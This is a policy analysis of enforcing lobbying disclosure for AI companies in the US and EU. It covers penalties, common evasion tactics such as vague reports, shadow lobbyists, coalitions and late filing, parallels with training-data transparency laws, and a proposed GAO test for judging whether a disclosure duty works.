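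Congress made 12,391 referrals for missing quarterly or contribution reports due for 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of these cases. Many of the unresolved cases involve people who no longer lobby for the firm in question. The prosecutors' office has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and told GAO this was enough. The office reported no civil or criminal action in 2025.

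The penalties prosecutors have won were for failing to file reports. *Lobbying Report Compliance* (Cunningham, 2025) describes three cases from 2013 to 2015. Biassi Business Services was ordered to pay $200,000 for 124 missing filings, or about $1,600 each. Alan Mauk Associates paid $30,000 and the Carmen Group paid $125,000. A year before the Carmen Group settled, journalists at the Center for Public Integrity criticised its reports for being vague. The firm had lobbied officials to forgive $130 million of a university's emergency loans, and described this as "Hurricane Katrina related recovery issues". The settlement did not mention the vague wording.

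Penalties like these would probably do little to deter a large developer. Suppose an outside audit costs $1 million, and Merrow wants Congress to pass the change that would spare it two audits, saving $2 million. If hiding the request raises its chance of success by five percentage points, secrecy is worth $100,000 on average. A 10% chance of the maximum $200,000 penalty costs $20,000 on average.

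A new disclosure law should impose automatic fines for late reports and much larger penalties, tied to the company's lobbying budget, for deliberate omissions. The Federal Election Commission has used a published schedule of fines for late and missing reports since 2000, so it doesn't have to sue each time. Companies should also be required to keep their records, and auditors should have the power to demand them.

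Rivals could help with enforcement because they often know what a competitor is lobbying for. The LDA does not let them sue over a false report. American law on deceptive marketing does let competitors sue, and the juice company POM Wonderful used it against Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. In lobbying, however, a rich company could use such a right to overwhelm a small advocacy group with lawsuits. It would be safer to let anyone complain to the enforcing agency and to require the agency to publish a reasoned answer within, say, 60 days.

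### Sanctions in the EU

The EU's Transparency Register cannot impose fines, because it is based on an agreement between the EU institutions, not on a law. According to the European Court of Auditors, the main sanction is removal from the register, sometimes with a ban on registering again for 20 working days to two years. Between 2019 and 2022, the register's secretariat removed an average of 990 lobbyists a year, nearly all of them after routine quality checks or because they had not updated their entries on time. Only six removals in those four years followed a complaint and investigation, and only one of the six lobbyists received a ban.

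Removal from the register can hurt a company more than a small fine, because senior Commission officials are allowed to meet only registered lobbyists. But this rule does not cover meetings with more junior staff, so a removed company could keep lobbying the people who work on the details of a law.

The Transparency Register's secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022 for more than 12,000 registrants. *The Transparency Register*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, notes that inaccurate entries persisted even though the secretariat reported 4,238 targeted checks that year. *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots* (2024) reports that the European Ombudsman found the secretariat had failed to carry out meaningful investigations. *Actions taken by the Transparency Register Secretariat*, the European Parliament's reply to the Ombudsman, maintains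 that staff investigate thoroughly, ask registrants for evidence and compare it with national company databases.

Countries with lobbying laws can punish violations more severely. The maximum fine is €50,000 in Germany and €60,000 in Austria, and courts in Ireland and Canada can send offenders to prison for up to two years.

### How companies can comply without informing anyone

The easiest method is to describe the lobbying vaguely. Cunningham read 20,883 reports on tax lobbying and scored each description from 0 to 3. A blank or a phrase such as "tax issues" scored 0, a broad type of tax scored 1, and a large tax bill without the relevant provision scored 2. A specific provision, narrow bill or particular issue scored 3, which Cunningham treats as full compliance.

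Only 68.4% of the reports scored 3. The share fell from almost 90% in 2008 to less than 50% in 2017, then recovered to about 60% by 2019. Part of the fall may have an innocent explanation, because Congress was writing a single large tax law in 2017 and many lobbyists just named it. But larger companies, whose requests matter most, filed less specific reports.

On a similar scale for AI, OpenAI's late-2025 list of four broad subjects would score 1 at best. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 would score 3 because it names bills, even though nine of its entries are vague. Researchers should therefore score each entry separately. They can also search for wording that a company repeats every quarter while the bills before Congress change.

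A company can also move work to advisers who do not register. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms in roles that might involve lobbying but did not register as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when these officials joined. This suggests that clients were paying for their help, though some firms may have hired them because business was already growing.

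National figures are consistent with such a shift. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted about 14,800 registered lobbyists in 2007 and 12,937 in 2023, while reported spending roughly kept pace with inflation. In one company's filings, the shift would appear as rising spending per named lobbyist. If a company keeps spending $1 million a quarter but stops listing four of its ten lobbyists, spending per lobbyist rises from $100,000 to $167,000. A reader could then check whether those four still work there.

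Companies can also make their lobbying harder to trace by working through trade associations. When a coalition hires a lobbyist, the LDA treats the coalition as the client, not its members. The lobbyist must name any organisation that helps to fund and direct the work, but GAO cannot independently identify these organisations, so it has to ask the lobbyists. In its latest sample, four lobbyists said they had worked with such an organisation, and one of the four had not reported it. Signs that a company is lobbying this way include its own lobbying total falling as an association's rises, or a new coalition that appears shortly before a vote and lists the same bills as the company. In the EU, registrants choose their own category, and the Court of Auditors warns that a group with outside funders could avoid naming them by declaring that it represents its own interests.

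Finally, a company can file too late. Suppose Merrow lobbies a Senate committee in January and misses the 20 April deadline. Congress makes most referrals within six months of the deadline, so prosecutors might receive the case by 20 October and then wait 60 days, until 19 December, for Merrow to respond. The bill may have become law months earlier. A researcher can detect late disclosure by comparing the dates of reports and corrections with the dates of votes. Corrections matter because an incomplete report can arrive on time. Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 reports in GAO's sample only after GAO contacted them.

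### The three gaps in AI data disclosure

Laws that make AI developers disclose their training data have similar problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines several, including the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their data. It identifies three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what they would need to disclose to achieve its purpose. For example, AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data include copyrighted work. But an author who wants to know whether the developer used her book would need a way to search the data, which the law does not provide.

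A law can require disclosures that no one checks. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI. In 1994, 48% of randomly sampled products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

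The impact gap arises when companies comply with a disclosure rule but behaviour doesn't change. Customers may not understand a disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After a new American rule on sesame labels, some food companies listed sesame in more products because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

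Lobbying disclosure has almost the same specification gap. It is meant to show what companies want from government, but the federal form does not require them to state it. The gap is easier to close for lobbying than for training data, because a training set may contain trade secrets and millions of people's personal information, whereas a lobbying request is something the company has already told an official. The model in *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) also implies that disclosing lobbyists' policy preferences can improve the information they give politicians, although some other kinds of transparency can make it worse.

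The enforcement gap is as wide for lobbying disclosure today as for training-data disclosure, but a determined government could narrow it further for lobbying. A lobbying meeting always involves an official, whose calendar and email can confirm it, whereas outsiders often cannot tell from a finished model what data it learned from. Honest disclosure of lobbying is also less risky for the company. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may be sued, while Merrow can lawfully ask for a higher audit threshold and risks only opposition by disclosing the request.

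The impact gap works differently, because citizens can't respond to a lobbying report by switching to another Congress, the way shoppers can respond to a label by switching brands. Lobbying disclosure has to work through rivals, journalists, advocacy groups and legislators who object in time, so it needs a few expert readers rather than millions of casual ones. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries like these, with a common format and a single place to file. For lobbying, that would do more good than a simpler form for the public.

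### Studies of what disclosure changes

Research on the effects of lobbying disclosure is thin, and little of it concerns AI. The clearest experiment, *Lobbying transparency and attitudes towards interest groups* (Crepaz, 2024), tested whether disclosure affects public trust. It showed some of its 569 participants in Ireland imitation pages from a lobbying register, with either a little or a lot of detail about lobbying by businesses and charities, while a control group saw neutral material. Regardless of detail, the register pages did not make people trust the lobbying groups more or think them less corrupt, but they did not worsen those attitudes either. Crepaz suggests that people may have little interest in lobbying or may not understand it well.

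An earlier study by Direnç Kanol, published in 2018, suggested the opposite. According to Crepaz, it found that people who knew that lobbying was more heavily regulated trusted government more and perceived less corruption. Both results could be right, because Kanol studied how knowing that rules exist relates to attitudes to politics in general, while Crepaz studied how the information itself relates to attitudes to the groups that lobby. People may be reassured that a register exists but not by what they read in it. If so, a useless register could raise trust as much as a good one, which would make trust a poor measure of success.

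Evidence about lobbying itself is also mixed. After Congress tightened the LDA in 2007, companies that had lobbied actively cut back, while those that had lobbied little did more. But the same law restricted gifts to politicians, and a financial crisis began soon afterwards, so nobody can attribute the change to disclosure alone. The findings on shadow lobbyists also suggest that some of the apparent cuts may be lobbying that is no longer disclosed. David Lowery and Virginia Gray compared American states in *How Some Rules Just Don't Matter* (1997) and found that stricter lobbying rules had little effect on how many groups lobbied or what kinds of groups they were.

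Patrick Flavin reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015). He compared states' policies with the opinions of their richer and poorer residents, and found that policy reflected both groups' opinions more equally in states with stricter lobbying rules. His finding does not necessarily contradict Lowery and Gray, since the same groups could keep lobbying but have less influence. However, states that adopt strict rules may already be more responsive to poorer residents, and the rules in these comparisons include more than disclosure. None of this research shows that a disclosure law has changed the text of a particular bill.

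### A test to set in advance

Because the evidence is so weak, a legislature should decide what would count as failure before the first report arrives. If a disclosure duty for AI lobbying took effect on 1 January 2028, GAO would measure the baseline in 2027 and publish its review by 30 June 2030, after two full years of filings.

AI lobbying reports might become more specific for unrelated reasons, so GAO should also score reports on subjects that the duty does not cover, such as drug prices. If the share of AI entries scoring 3 rose from 50% to 80% while the share for drug prices rose from 60% to 65%, GAO could attribute about 25 points of the improvement to the duty. With 400 entries in each of the four samples, the margin of error on that figure is about 10 points. Two people reading all 1,600 entries at five minutes each would need about 270 hours in total, which is little work for evaluating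 a national law.

GAO would use five measures. The thresholds are judgments, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Measure | 2027 baseline | Failure in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI entries that score 3 for specificity | Score 400 current entries | Gain of less than 20 points over other subjects |
| Meetings in officials' calendars that also appear in company reports | Near zero, since the current form does not list meetings | Less than 80% of 200 sampled meetings |
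| Requests that the public could read before the first committee vote | Compare current filing dates with vote dates | Less than 75% |
| Payments to associations and outside advisers that companies left out | Audit the accounts of 30 volunteers | More than 10% of the money |
| AI bills on which a legislator, rival or journalist used a filing to challenge a provision | Search the record for 50 bills | No more than in 2027 |

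The calendar check is the most important test of honesty because it can catch companies that never registered. GAO could start with federal agencies, since Congress would have to open its own members' calendars through its internal rules. Payment auditors would need the power to demand companies' accounts, or the companies with the most to hide would decline to take part.

A fall in reported lobbying should not count as success, because the lobbying may have moved to associations or unregistered advisers. The passage or defeat of a particular AI bill should not count as success either, because it depends on much more than disclosure.

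If the duty failed any of the first four measures, Congress would have evidence that companies were evading it. The enforcing agency would then have one year to improve its audits and penalties before GAO measured again, and the duty would end if it failed a second time. If the reports were specific, accurate and timely but people used them to challenge provisions no more often than in 2027, better enforcement would not help. In that case, the statute should end the detailed fields on 31 December 2030 unless Congress voted to keep them.
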